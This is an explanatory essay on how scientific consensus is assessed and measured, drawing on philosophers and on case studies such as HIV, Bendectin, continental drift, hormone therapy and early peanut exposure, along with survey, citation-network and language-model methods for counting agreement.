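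Solomon's own account, in *Social Empiricism*, does not treat agreement as the goal of inquiry. She calls anything that influences a scientist's choice of theory a "decision vector". Empirical vectors attract scientists to a theory because of its successes, such as accurate predictions or working technology. Non-empirical ones include pride, ideology and a taste for simplicity. Scientists may keep their non-empirical vectors, but Solomon asks that the empirical ones be spread across competing theories in proportion to each theory's success, so that a theory with some success keeps some supporters. A consensus is therefore justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, which she thinks is rare.

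Miller reports that Alison Wylie and Longino both find this account incomplete. The prejudices and differences in status that spoil open debate would also spoil a fair distribution of effort, and Solomon does not explain how to prevent that or whom an outsider should trust in the meantime. Her standard is also very strict, because the consensus would be unjustified if a rival theory had even one minor success where the accepted theory had failed.

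Miller used to dismiss tests of process such as Longino's because good procedures can have bad outcomes. He still thinks they can, but in his Cambridge book, from late 2024, he treats the two approaches as complementary. Scientists can use rules about process to reach a knowledge-based consensus, while outsiders can use his conditions to assess one that already exists. Both approaches often involve checking the same facts, since judging whether the evidence is consilient requires looking at how scientists produced it and what alternatives they considered. Oreskes has also moved closer to Miller. In her revised list, from 2019, she asks whether the community is diverse in its people as well as its methods, whether dissenters have had ample opportunity to make their case, and whether the community is open to new information and able to criticise itself.

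The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that laypeople should rely on the consensus when the experts are honest and argue in the normal scientific way. He admits that experts will sometimes be wrong, but asks what the alternative is: "Will you just ask your mum, or flip a coin?" Miller responds with the example of the British government, which early in 2020 accepted its scientific advisers' view that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical. Two parliamentary committees later saw "a degree of groupthink" in this and said that ministers should have questioned the advice. Miller concedes that the committees had the benefit of hindsight. Questioning the advisers might have revealed how narrow their evidence was, but ministers still would not have known whether lockdowns worked.

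### HIV as the cause of AIDS

Miller uses HIV as an example of a consensus that exists despite dissent. He does not test it against his three conditions, but it meets them well. Virologists found the virus in patients. Haemophiliacs who caught it from contaminated clotting factor developed AIDS, while uninfected haemophiliacs generally did not. Infected mothers passed it to their babies, who developed AIDS as well. From the mid-1990s, combinations of drugs that stop the virus from multiplying sharply reduced deaths. A flaw in the laboratory work would not explain why AIDS developed mainly in the infected haemophiliacs, or why the drugs worked.

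The best-known dissenter, the biologist Peter Duesberg, blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, an early treatment for it. But haemophiliacs were dying of AIDS years before AZT came into use, and few of them had a history of drug abuse.

The people who agree that HIV causes AIDS are diverse in the ways that matter most, working in many countries and for universities, public agencies, hospitals and companies. Drug companies profit from that belief, so their agreement alone would count for little, but publicly funded researchers with no stake in the drugs reached the same conclusion. Miller's remark that the scientific mainstream suppresses the dissenters is a reason to look closely at this consensus. If scientists were suppressing evidence, the consensus would fail the condition of apparent consilience, but refusing to give an opinion a platform is not suppressing evidence.

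### Bendectin and birth defects

Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, is a harder case. From the early 1980s, American families sued its manufacturer, Merrell, claiming that the drug had caused birth defects. Trial courts tended to rule for the families at first, but from the mid-1980s they increasingly ruled for Merrell. This was partly because scientists were coming to agree that studies of human populations were the most reliable evidence and that these studies did not show the drug to be harmful. Miller argues in *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts* that the judges should not have relied on this agreement.

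Most of the epidemiological studies of Bendectin published between 1981 and 1994 found no effect, and a few were inconclusive. The animal studies were more mixed. Of the nine conducted between 1981 and 1988, four found harm, three found none and two were inconclusive. In 1985 a group of toxicologists wrote to the journal *Teratology* that they doubted anyone had established the drug's safety. Animal research on Bendectin then practically stopped, while courts increasingly refused to rely on such studies or even to admit them.

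Miller concludes that the consensus was neither consilient nor socially diverse. One kind of evidence, produced by one profession, had prevailed over the others. The courts had also helped create the agreement they then cited, because their decisions removed much of the demand for animal research. Miller refers to this work in his later survey of the field, when he warns that a consensus can emerge "prematurely" and that courts may then defer to it unjustly.

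He argues only that judges needed to justify their decisions by the evidence rather than by the number of scientists who accepted it. He does not say that Bendectin caused birth defects, that the courts reached the wrong verdicts, or that the evidence was too weak to support them. Nor does he insist that the animal research should have continued, since Merrell had already taken the drug off the market and public money might have been better spent elsewhere.

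The animal studies are less troubling than a simple count suggests. Joseph Sanders, who wrote a history of the litigation, points out that such studies predict more birth defects in humans than occur. Researchers save money by giving large doses to a small number of animals, and at very large doses almost any substance is harmful. If a safe drug would produce positive results nearly as often as a dangerous one, four positive studies out of nine are weak evidence that a drug is dangerous.

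The overall rate of birth defects also supports the epidemiologists. Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), a post on a legal blog that sides with the defence, reports that for several years roughly half of all pregnant women took Bendectin, and that the rate did not change when Merrell withdrew the drug. This is strong evidence against a large effect, because if the drug had doubled the risk, the rate would have fallen by a third after the withdrawal. It is much weaker evidence against a small effect. If the drug had raised the risk by a tenth, the rate would have fallen by less than 5 per cent, which could easily have gone unnoticed given the other causes of birth defects.

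With this evidence included, the consensus on Bendectin looks more like knowledge than Miller allows, though his complaint about how the courts used it still has some merit. The case also shows a problem with his second condition, apparent consilience, because whether animal studies seem to contradict human ones depends on who reads them. An epidemiologist may regard the four warnings a layperson sees as the false alarms expected at high doses.

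This matters because Miller maintains that judges and juries are qualified to assess a consensus. He thinks they would be making a social judgement, like deciding what a "reasonable person" would do, rather than a scientific one. The legal scholar Cheng, in *The Consensus Rule*, asks less of them. He proposes that courts stop asking whether a drug causes a disease and ask only whether the relevant scientific community believes it does, because laypeople are competent to answer the second question. His rule would be easier to apply, but unlike Miller's conditions, it would have given the Bendectin judges no reason to ask why the animal research had stopped. Even with Miller's conditions, though, to decide whether the four positive studies mattered, the judges would have had to learn some toxicology or find a toxicologist they trusted.

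## How often has expert consensus been wrong?

A consensus can pass every test available at the time and still be wrong. The pessimistic induction is the argument that because past experts agreed on claims that later proved false, and present experts are no less fallible, many of the claims experts agree on today are probably false too.

The argument goes back at least to Paris in the 1890s, when critics such as Leo Tolstoy pointed to the rapid turnover of theories and people spoke of the "bankruptcy of science". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré replied in 1900 that something survives from each abandoned theory. Fresnel's equations for reflected light, for example, outlived the ether he had used to explain them. The philosopher Larry Laudan published the best-known list of failed theories in 1981.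 *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist* counts the miasmatic theory of disease, which blamed epidemics on foul air, among such failures.

Eminent scientists have also been badly overconfident. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers quotes the physicist Albert Michelson, who wrote in 1903 that the chance of new discoveries supplanting the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum mechanics soon transformed physics.

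However, a list of failures does not give a failure rate. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* points out that the argument projects the proportion of false theories in the past onto the present, which requires a random sample. Laudan chose his examples to make a case. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi drew 40 entries at random from 1,046 in two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science. Scientists still accept 32 of the 40 things described, have abandoned three and are debating five.

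This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the dictionaries mainly explain current science, although they include some discarded ideas such as phlogiston. Many of the 40 entries are also things such as enzymes and molecules, rather than claims on which experts agreed. Mizrahi adds, citing the philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach, that scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5 per cent of all scientific work to date. That is a good reason not to judge modern science by those theories, but recent theories have also had less time to fail.

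### A threshold for claims that will last

In *What is future-proof science?*, the opening chapter of *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers (2022) accepts that experts have often been wrong but argues that outsiders can identify some claims that will last as long as science does. He sets two conditions for such claims. At least 95 per cent of the scientific community must be willing to state the claim without hedging and call it an established scientific fact, and that community must be large, international and diverse in its perspectives. He maintains that nobody has ever overturned a claim that met both conditions.

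He gives several reasons for trusting such agreement. The evidence for most claims is too vast and specialised for any one scientist to assess, so the community's judgement is the best substitute. Science also rewards people who find mistakes, and if there were still room for doubt, many more than 5 per cent would probably express it. In *When is a Fact a Fact?* (Bacevic and Vickers), he adds that scientists differ in their politics, personalities and attitudes to risk, so it takes a great deal of evidence for them all to agree. The exact figure is a matter of judgement. He regards 80 per cent as a weak consensus and 90 or 95 per cent as a strong one, and thinks science never reaches 100.

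His best evidence comes from cases in which scientists agreed on something before they could observe it. For example, they later used microscopes to confirm the hexagonal shape of the benzene molecule. But these cases involve structures and processes that scientists could eventually observe with instruments, and they can't use a microscope to find out whether taking a pill for ten years prevents heart attacks.

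A perfect record is also limited evidence of a low failure rate. The book gives 30 specific facts as examples. Even if they were a random sample of claims that met the conditions, 30 successes and no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent, since a rate that high would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent by the same standard would take about 300 successes with no failures. The 30 are also not a random sample, because Vickers chose claims that he already considered established.

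### Continental drift

The rejection of continental drift is the hardest case for Vickers. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and later moved apart. He cited matching coastlines, rock formations and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, and traces of glaciers in places that are now too warm for them. Most earth scientists dismissed the idea for about half a century.

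The usual explanation is that nobody could say what moved the continents. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, calls this false. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that convection currents in the earth's mantle carried the continents along, which is close to the modern explanation, and many geologists read his papers. She attributes the hostility of American geologists to three earlier commitments:

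- They believed that good scientists weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, and thought that Wegener had started with his theory and then looked for support.
- They relied on a model of how the earth's crust floats that had made very accurate predictions across the United States and that seemed incompatible with drift.
- They interpreted the past by assuming that it resembled the present, whereas drift implied that today's arrangement of continents and climates was only one of many.

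In 1933 two geologists explained matching fossils on different continents by proposing that narrow strips of land had once linked the continents and then sunk. No other evidence supported this idea, but American geologists widely accepted it.

Opinion on continental drift differed by country. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, describes American earth scientists as united against the theory, although Reginald Daly of Harvard defended it. She finds that Europeans were receptive much earlier. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026) reports that the theory had proportionally more supporters in Europe's colonies and former colonies. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit, for example, travelled to South America and found rock layers that matched those at home. The historian Henry Frankel thinks that geologists mostly trusted local observations, so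 those whose local rocks posed no puzzle had little reason to take drift seriously. New magnetic evidence from rocks and the sea floor had convinced nearly everyone by 1970, and scientists later measured the continents' movement directly.

In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers argues that the rejection of continental drift is not a counterexample, because the geologists who denied drift never met his conditions. The philosopher David Harker objects that they could easily have met them if the profession's membership had been slightly different. Vickers replies that this did not happen. His reply protects his historical claim, but Harker's objection still matters to anyone relying on the test, because a test that has avoided failure by luck may fail next time.

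Vickers treats nineteenth-century physics similarly. Physicists agreed on claims that later proved false, but he argues that they were not diverse enough, since at least 99 per cent were men and most were wealthy and from a few Western countries. He also suggests that a community with more women would have been more cautious. The history of continental drift instead supports diversity of training and geographical experience. American women trained in the same departments would have learned the same methods and the same model of the crust, while the dissenters were mostly people who had trained elsewhere or seen other continents. It therefore helps an outsider to check whether experts in other countries agree, especially when a national body announces a consensus.

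### What the critics say about the threshold

Alai (2022), in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, argues that a good historical record is not enough without an explanation of why 95 per cent agreement should indicate that a claim is true. If scientists can reach that level by following one another, past successes are weak evidence about the next case. He also warns that experts may agree on something that is only partly true. "All swans are white" worked well for Europeans, who had seen only white swans, but it was false. Alai therefore thinks it safer to conclude that a claim experts agree on is at least partly true.

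Vickers replies that scientists can word a claim so that no foreseeable discovery would overturn it. "Smoking causes cancer", for example, will survive any change in the account of how smoking does so. This works, but the claims safest from revision leave out doses, effect sizes and exceptions, which doctors and ministers often need to know.

Another critic, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, asks what practical difference it makes to be certain rather than fairly sure. Vickers agrees that a government which must act quickly may have to rely on the view that currently seems most likely to be right. His critics also doubt that a layperson could tell whether agreement had passed 95 per cent. Vickers suggests checking whether specialists still debate the question at their conferences. He, Adamo and colleagues have also begun to survey scientists directly, in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining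 scientific opinion*.

### Counting reversals in medicine

Medicine comes closer to providing a count of such errors, because researchers sometimes run randomised trials of treatments that doctors already use. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles that assessed a medical practice, 363 tested an established one. The study counted a practice as reversed when it proved no better than a lesser or earlier standard of care. By that definition, 146 of the 363 articles (40 per cent) reversed the practice, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive. The lead author, the oncologist Vinay Prasad, later ran the vaccine division of the US Food and Drug Administration.

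Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) examined more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals, or about 13 per cent. This percentage differs from the earlier one mainly because its total includes trials of new treatments. The earlier figure would be 11 per cent if calculated in roughly the same way. In 2021 Haslam and colleagues added 64 reversals from three cancer journals. Doctors had been using the practices in those 64 cases for a median of nine years.

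The 40 per cent failure rate in the audits comes from practices that researchers chose to test, so it can't be taken as the error rate for everything doctors agree on. Researchers rarely get money or ethical approval for a trial unless there is real doubt about the treatment. For example, nobody randomly withholds insulin from children with type 1 diabetes. Suppose medicine has 1,000 established practices, and researchers test the 100 most doubtful and find that 40 fail. If 2 per cent of the other 900 are also mistaken, the overall rate is about 6 per cent. If the untested practices are as bad as the tested ones, it is 40 per cent. The audits are compatible with both rates. They also include some practices that were in common use but that many doctors had never accepted.

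### Peanuts in infancy

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy should not eat peanuts until the age of three. British government advisers had issued similar guidance in 1998. The reasoning was that early exposure might cause an allergy because an infant's gut and immune system are immature. The available trials had mostly tested avoiding several foods at once, and the early benefits they found did not last. None had tested avoiding peanuts alone.

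Doubts grew before anyone ran the decisive trial. The Academy withdrew its advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. That year, a team led by the allergist Gideon Lack reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish schoolchildren in Britain as in Israel, where babies commonly eat peanut snacks. The two groups had similar ancestry, but other differences between the countries could have explained the gap.

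Lack's team then ran the LEAP trial, published in 2015. They randomly assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until age five. About 17 per cent of the avoiders developed peanut allergy, compared with 3 per cent of the eaters. A follow-up in 2024 found that most of the difference remained at about age 12, after the children had been free to eat or avoid peanut for several years.

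The old advice had probably caused some of the allergies it was supposed to prevent. The mistake was to base advice for parents on a plausible mechanism without testing whether the advice worked. The trial did not overturn immunologists' account of what happens during an allergic reaction.

### Hormone therapy after the menopause

The advice on hormone therapy had much better support. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed more than 120,000 American nurses, women who took hormones after menopause had roughly 40 per cent less coronary heart disease than those who did not. Other observational studies agreed, and trials showed that oestrogen improved cholesterol levels. In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised all postmenopausal women to consider hormones as a preventive treatment and thought women with heart disease were likely to benefit.

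The Women's Health Initiative tested this on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, who took either oestrogen with a progestin or a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of about five years. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were seven more coronary events, eight more strokes, eight more blood clots in the lungs and eight more invasive breast cancers, but six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures.

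The earlier evidence had seemed consilient, which shows how weak that condition can be. The observational studies largely shared a flaw, because the women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off to begin with. Many of these women had also started treatment earlier in life than the women in the trial. The cholesterol trials were a different kind of evidence, but they did not measure heart attacks.

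Later analyses narrowed the trial's conclusion as well. Its participants were 63 on average, whereas most women who seek treatment for hot flushes are much younger. In 2007 the investigators pooled this trial with a companion trial of oestrogen alone. Among women less than ten years past the menopause, those on hormones had about 24 per cent fewer coronary events, although chance could explain the difference. Among women at least 20 years past it, those on hormones had 28 per cent more. Oestrogen alone did not increase breast cancer in the companion trial. In 2008 Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as though they came from a trial, and most of the conflict between the two studies disappeared. After 18 years, death rates in the hormone and placebo groups were almost the same.

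The original claim was that postmenopausal women in general should take hormones to prevent chronic disease, and the US Preventive Services Task Force still recommended against this in 2022. But many doctors and patients went further in 2002 and concluded that hormones were too dangerous even for younger women with severe symptoms. In November 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove most of the prominent warnings it had put on these drugs after the trial.

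### Which agreements last

Neuman and colleagues (2014) avoided the problem of testing only doubtful practices by checking whether all 619 of the strongest recommendations in 11 American cardiology guidelines were still in the next edition. The guideline panels had kept 80 per cent, downgraded or reversed 9 per cent and dropped the rest. They kept about 90 per cent of the recommendations based on several randomised trials, 81 per cent of those based on one trial or on observational studies, and 74 per cent of those based on expert opinion. A panel can keep a recommendation that is wrong, and cardiology has more trials than most fields, but the pattern fits the two cases above.

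The number of studies matters less than whether they could have exposed the error. One large trial revealed the mistake about hormone therapy, which another ten observational studies of hormone users would probably have repeated. Different kinds of evidence help if they have different weaknesses and measure the outcome in question. The case that smoking causes lung cancer is strong because it combines the higher risk among heavier smokers, the fall in risk after people quit and the carcinogens chemists have found in smoke.

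Recommendations are easier to overturn than the facts behind them because they require more judgements to be correct. If a recommendation depends on four independent judgements, about the cause, the size of the benefit, the harms and the people it applies to, and each is 90 per cent likely to be correct, the chance that all four are correct is only about 66 per cent. New treatments and changing costs can also make advice obsolete even if it was correct when given.

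Experts can agree on a factual claim about a mechanism and still be wrong. Doctors wrongly blamed stomach acid for ulcers, and American geologists wrongly rejected the idea that continents move. In 2020 scientists quickly established that a virus causes COVID-19, and that finding has held, but health authorities were slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air.

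## How is agreement among scientists measured?

Vickers's 95 per cent threshold is useful only to someone who can find out how many scientists agree. Researchers can do this by reading papers and recording the position each one takes, by analysing which papers cite which, or by asking scientists directly.

### Reading and coding papers

The 97 per cent figure for agreement on human-caused warming comes largely from studies of abstracts, the summaries at the start of scientific papers. Oreskes did the first well-known study of this kind in 2004. She examined 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 that matched the search term "global climate change" and found none that rejected human-caused warming. She counted 75 per cent as endorsing it, assuming that papers about the effects of warming or ways to limit it accepted that humans were causing it.

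Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, applied the method on a larger scale, with volunteers from the Skeptical Science website:

1. They searched an index of journals for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". After removing unsuitable items, they had 11,944 abstracts.
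2. They wrote a seven-point scale running from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit rejection, with "no position" in the middle.
3. Two volunteers rated each abstract separately, without seeing the authors, journal or date.
4. The two ratings differed for 33 per cent of abstracts. After the volunteers had compared their reasons anonymously, 16 per cent still differed, and a third person decided those.
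5. They invited 8,547 authors to rate their own papers on the same scale.

The volunteers found that 66.4 per cent of the abstracts took no position, 32.6 per cent endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7 per cent rejected it and 0.3 per cent called the cause uncertain. Cook and colleagues got the 97 per cent figure by dividing the number of endorsements by the number of abstracts that took a position, which left out the other two-thirds. People who quote the figure often omit this qualification. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) recall it in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* as a headline about 97 per cent of "the world's science".

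Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise for papers published since 2012. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125, discarded 282 that were not about climate science, and found four that rejected human-caused warming. The percentage in each study depends on how one treats the silent abstracts:

| Treatment of abstracts with no position | Cook and colleagues | Lynas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not agreeing | 32.6% | 31.1% |
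| Leave them out | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Count them as agreeing | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Cook and colleagues argue that scientists seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts, and scientists' ratings of their own papers support this. They rated only 35.5 per cent of the full papers as taking no position, and 97.2 per cent of the rest as endorsing human-caused warming. By these ratings, more than half of the papers whose abstracts took no position endorsed it in the full text. Only 14 per cent of the scientists contacted replied, and those who agreed with the consensus may have been keener to do so, but the ratings are still good evidence against treating the lack of a stated position as doubt.

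Lynas and colleagues prefer to count papers that take no position on human-caused warming as agreeing that it is real. They think it very unlikely that researchers who doubted it would publish study after study of its effects without ever raising the question. That is reasonable for climate research, but it would be a bad general rule, because a claim that nobody had examined would show 100 per cent agreement. Leaving out the papers that take no position is safer, provided that anyone who quotes the result says they were excluded.

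The economist Richard Tol, who does not dispute the consensus itself, criticised the study in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016). He objected that its results differed from those of earlier studies, that many abstracts were unaccounted for, and that nobody had tested for systematic differences between raters. The study also did not explain how it had kept the raters independent of one another. Cook and several researchers who had run earlier surveys replied that those surveys put agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90 to 100 per cent, and that Tol got lower figures by including groups such as economic geologists.

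The volunteers all accepted human-caused warming, which Cook and colleagues acknowledge could have biased their ratings. However, that bias would be expected to inflate endorsement, and the volunteers recorded less of it than the papers' own authors did. A more serious limitation is that the method counts only published papers, so it would miss any dissenting work that journals had rejected. The choice of search terms matters too, since Cook's would have missed most of the sceptical papers that Lynas and colleagues found.

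Coding rules can change the result even when two studies rate almost the same papers. Cook and colleagues compared their ratings with those of Oreskes for 1993 to 2003. Like her, they found no rejections, but they counted only 28 per cent of the abstracts as endorsements, because they did not assume that papers on effects or remedies accepted the cause.

### Following the citations

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010) wanted to measure consensus without having to judge what each paper meant. adams and Light (2015) explain their method in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*. It starts with a search for papers on a question, such as whether sunlight causes cancer. A computer links each paper to those it cites and sorts them into communities of papers that mostly cite one another. It repeats this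 for successive periods of several years.

The researchers then calculate the network's modularity, which is the share of citations that stay within a community minus the share expected to do so by chance. In a literature with two equal camps, chance alone would keep half of the citations inside them, so the modularity is 0.4 if 90 per cent stay inside and 0.05 if only 55 per cent do. The researchers adjust the score for the number of papers. A high adjusted score suggests rival schools, and one that falls and stays low suggests that the field has settled its main question.

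Scientists now agree that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't, and Shwed and Bearman tested the measure on these and other settled questions. They then applied it to mobile phones and cancer, and to vaccines and autism. They distinguish three patterns. In a "spiral", which they saw in climate research, scientists quickly answer one question and move on to new ones. In a "cyclical" pattern, as in smoking research in the 1950s, they keep returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism followed a "flat" pattern, which Shwed and Bearman attribute to scientists answering irrelevant criticism from outside. Scientists may therefore keep publishing papers on a question even when they agree on the answer.

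The score shows whether a field agrees, but not what it agrees on. When adams and Light studied research on the children of same-sex parents, they had to read the most-cited papers to learn that the consensus was "no differences" between these children and others. This brought back some of the judgement the method was supposed to avoid.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting communities through network data*, object that the measure treats every citation as positive, even when one paper cites another to attack it. They show that a small proportion of negative citations is enough to change the communities significantly. They also argue that the communities may be specialised subfields rather than opposing camps, and that scientists who don't cite each other don't necessarily disagree.

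Research on HIV supports the point about subfields. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* examined articles from two AIDS journals, using a related network that links papers with shared references, and found that modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008. Specialisation explains this rise much better than growing dispute does, because effective drugs strengthened the case that HIV causes AIDS during those years. Smoking research in the 1970s also scored as unexpectedly contested. A project summary on the research-funding website Grantome attributes this to scientists who were working on a safer cigarette, which is a different question from whether cigarettes cause cancer.

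Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that their critics had misunderstood the role of the communities. They added that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require expertise, which would destroy the method's neutrality. This is a fair defence of its neutrality, but a neutral method can still measure something other than agreement.

Another approach is to search the text of papers for signs of disagreement. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) looked for sentences that cite other work and contain phrases such as "contrary to previous studies" or "no consensus", and checked samples by hand. Across some four million articles, disagreement was most common in the social sciences and humanities and least common in mathematics and computer science. Their definition covers conflicting models and measurements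 as well as direct contradiction, so a field could score highly even if its members argued only about the size of an effect they all accept.

### Asking scientists

Published work may not address the exact statement that a minister or a court cares about, and it may be out of date. A survey avoids both problems, and so does a Delphi panel, in which selected experts answer the same questions over several rounds. However, it is hard to get busy people to reply to surveys.

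Vickers and colleagues tried to solve this by limiting the survey to one statement and having someone at each scientist's own institution send the invitation. In June 2023 they asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science has "put it beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19, with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a leading climate survey. Overall, 93.2 per cent agreed or strongly agreed.

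Agreement stood at 95.2 per cent halfway through the survey, before the reminder email. The total then fell because only about 89 per cent of the later respondents agreed. A subsequent survey of astrobiologists showed a similar decline.

The result also varied widely between institutions. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, only 78 per cent agreed. Six months later the team reworded the statement and asked scientists there, in Spanish, whether they agreed that scientific evidence shows the disease is caused by a virus. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. Vickers and colleagues suggest that "beyond reasonable doubt" seemed awkward to Argentine scientists, many of whom had studied philosophy of science. The local coordinator had also introduced herself as a philosopher, so some may have thought she was testing their grasp of philosophical subtleties. The second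 group was smaller and partly self-selected, but a change of opinion about the virus would not easily explain a difference of more than 20 points.

They offer several other reasons why people might not have agreed:

- Some may have chosen "neutral" to avoid answering.
- Some hold that nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt.
- Some thought the statement too simple. One participant said that a virus triggers COVID-19 but that lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it.
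- Some enjoy being contrary, and others were careless or mischievous.
- "Strongly disagree" was the first option on the list, which may have attracted a few people.

The score for one of the most basic facts about the pandemic was therefore below the 95 per cent that Vickers requires for an established fact, and below the 97 per cent reported for human-caused warming. A survey of thousands of people will always include some odd answers and misunderstandings, so a score a few points short of 100 is not evidence of a real dispute, or that scientists are less sure about the virus than about the climate.

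### Automating the count

Language models could make coding papers much cheaper, but an early test was discouraging. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) gave models 8,094 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, and asked how confident the panel's experts had been in each. The models were right at most 47 per cent of the time and tended to overstate the experts' confidence when it was low or medium.

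Newer models do better on some tasks. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compared two OpenAI models, both since superseded, with human coders on the same 536 papers. The better model, GPT-5.0, matched the human coders on 85 per cent of free-text items but only 66 per cent of multiple-choice ones. Sorting abstracts into "endorses", "rejects" and "no position" is a multiple-choice task. This sorting is difficult for people too, as the initial disagreements between Cook's volunteers show.

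Repeated runs of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, so using several models helps for the same reason that using independent experts does. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), the majority answer from five runs of one model matched the reference data 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent when the researchers spread the five runs across different models. They recommend sending cases on which models disagree to human experts. They also found that agreement between models sometimes exposed errors in the reference data.

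Those results concern extracting details from individual papers. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) attempted to extract the consensus of a whole field, high-temperature superconductivity, which studies materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The models traced how physicists moved from one dominant explanation to several competing ones. But the researchers warn that such a result can reproduce the biases and gaps of the literature. Better models will make fewer reading errors, but they still can't recover unpublished opinions.

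### What moves the figure

The meaning of a high percentage of agreement depends on how the claim is worded. Cook and colleagues define the consensus as the view that humans are very likely causing most of the current warming, but they also counted abstracts that only said or implied that humans contribute to it. Lynas and colleagues used the same scale. Of the 845 climate abstracts in their sample that endorsed human-caused warming, only 19 explicitly called humans the primary cause. The other authors probably agreed with that, but their abstracts are direct evidence only for the weaker claim that humans contribute.

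The choice of experts can matter as much. In a 2009 survey of earth scientists, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. About 82 per cent of all respondents said yes, compared with 75 of the 77 who specialised in climate research and published mainly on it. The specialists knew the evidence better, but a narrow group is more likely to share a bias. Vickers and colleagues prefer to ask widely, partly because people have used the idea of a "true expert" to exclude important voices. Asking widely made little difference on the cause of COVID-19, since 93.5 per cent of physicists agreed, but most physicists would know no more than other laypeople about whether a vaccine causes a rare heart condition.

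People who don't reply may also think differently from those who do. If the two-thirds who didn't reply to the COVID-19 survey would have agreed as often as the late respondents, the true figure would be about 91 per cent. The uncertainty grows as the response rate falls, and only 14.8 per cent replied to a survey on the origin of COVID-19. If 15 per cent of a field reply to a survey and 80 per cent of them agree, agreement in the whole field could be anywhere from 12 to 97 per cent, and narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

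Finally, researchers must decide whether to count neutral replies. If 80 of 100 respondents agree, 5 disagree and 15 are neutral, agreement is 80 per cent of all replies or 94 per cent of those who took a side. Researchers can also give "strongly agree" more weight than "agree". Vickers and colleagues note that these two choices alone produce four different scores from their data, so whether health scientists had reached 95 per cent agreement depends on the method. They recommend comparing surveys that use the same method, with the result for the claim that a virus causes COVID-19 as a baseline. A vaccine claim that scored 91 per cent on the same survey would have almost as much support as the baseline claim, whereas a score of 60 per cent would suggest a real division.

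## How do expert panels arrive at official consensus statements?

A consensus statement is a document in which a convened panel records what its members agree on. Governments and medical bodies often want one instead of a survey, which counts opinions that scientists already hold. The organisers choose the panel's members, the questions and the rules for reaching agreement, and each choice can change the result.

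### The NIH consensus conferences

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began holding consensus conferences in 1977, after Congress raised concerns about new medical technologies, and continued them until 2013. According to a review by the National Academies, a topic had to matter to public health and affect many people to be chosen. It also had to involve either a scientific controversy that a conference could clarify or a gap between what researchers knew and what doctors did.

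The panel heard speakers from all sides of the question and released a draft statement late on the third and final day. In the six weeks or so before the final version, the panel could correct facts and improve the wording but not change its findings. NIH described each statement as a "snapshot in time", not government policy. The organisers still expected doctors to change their practice once they learned that the experts agreed, according to the National Academies review.

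Solomon's complaint that the ulcer conference came too late is part of a broader case against such meetings. As Miller summarises, a statement is premature if the evidence is not yet sufficient to answer the question, and redundant if the evidence is already clear. A conference helps only when the evidence is sufficient but not yet clear, and Solomon thinks the NIH usually missed that moment. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel reply that panels answer interface questions that do not arise in ordinary research, and can explain the reasoning behind their answers, which a tally of the evidence does not do.

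The objection that consensus statements come too late is a weak one against a programme meant to change medical practice, since many doctors may not have heard what researchers agreed on years earlier. Issuing a statement too early is a more serious problem, because a panel with three days to write it is under pressure to agree on something, and doctors may act on what the panel says. Panels could resist that pressure, though, as the 1994 ulcer panel did when it called some of the data insufficient.

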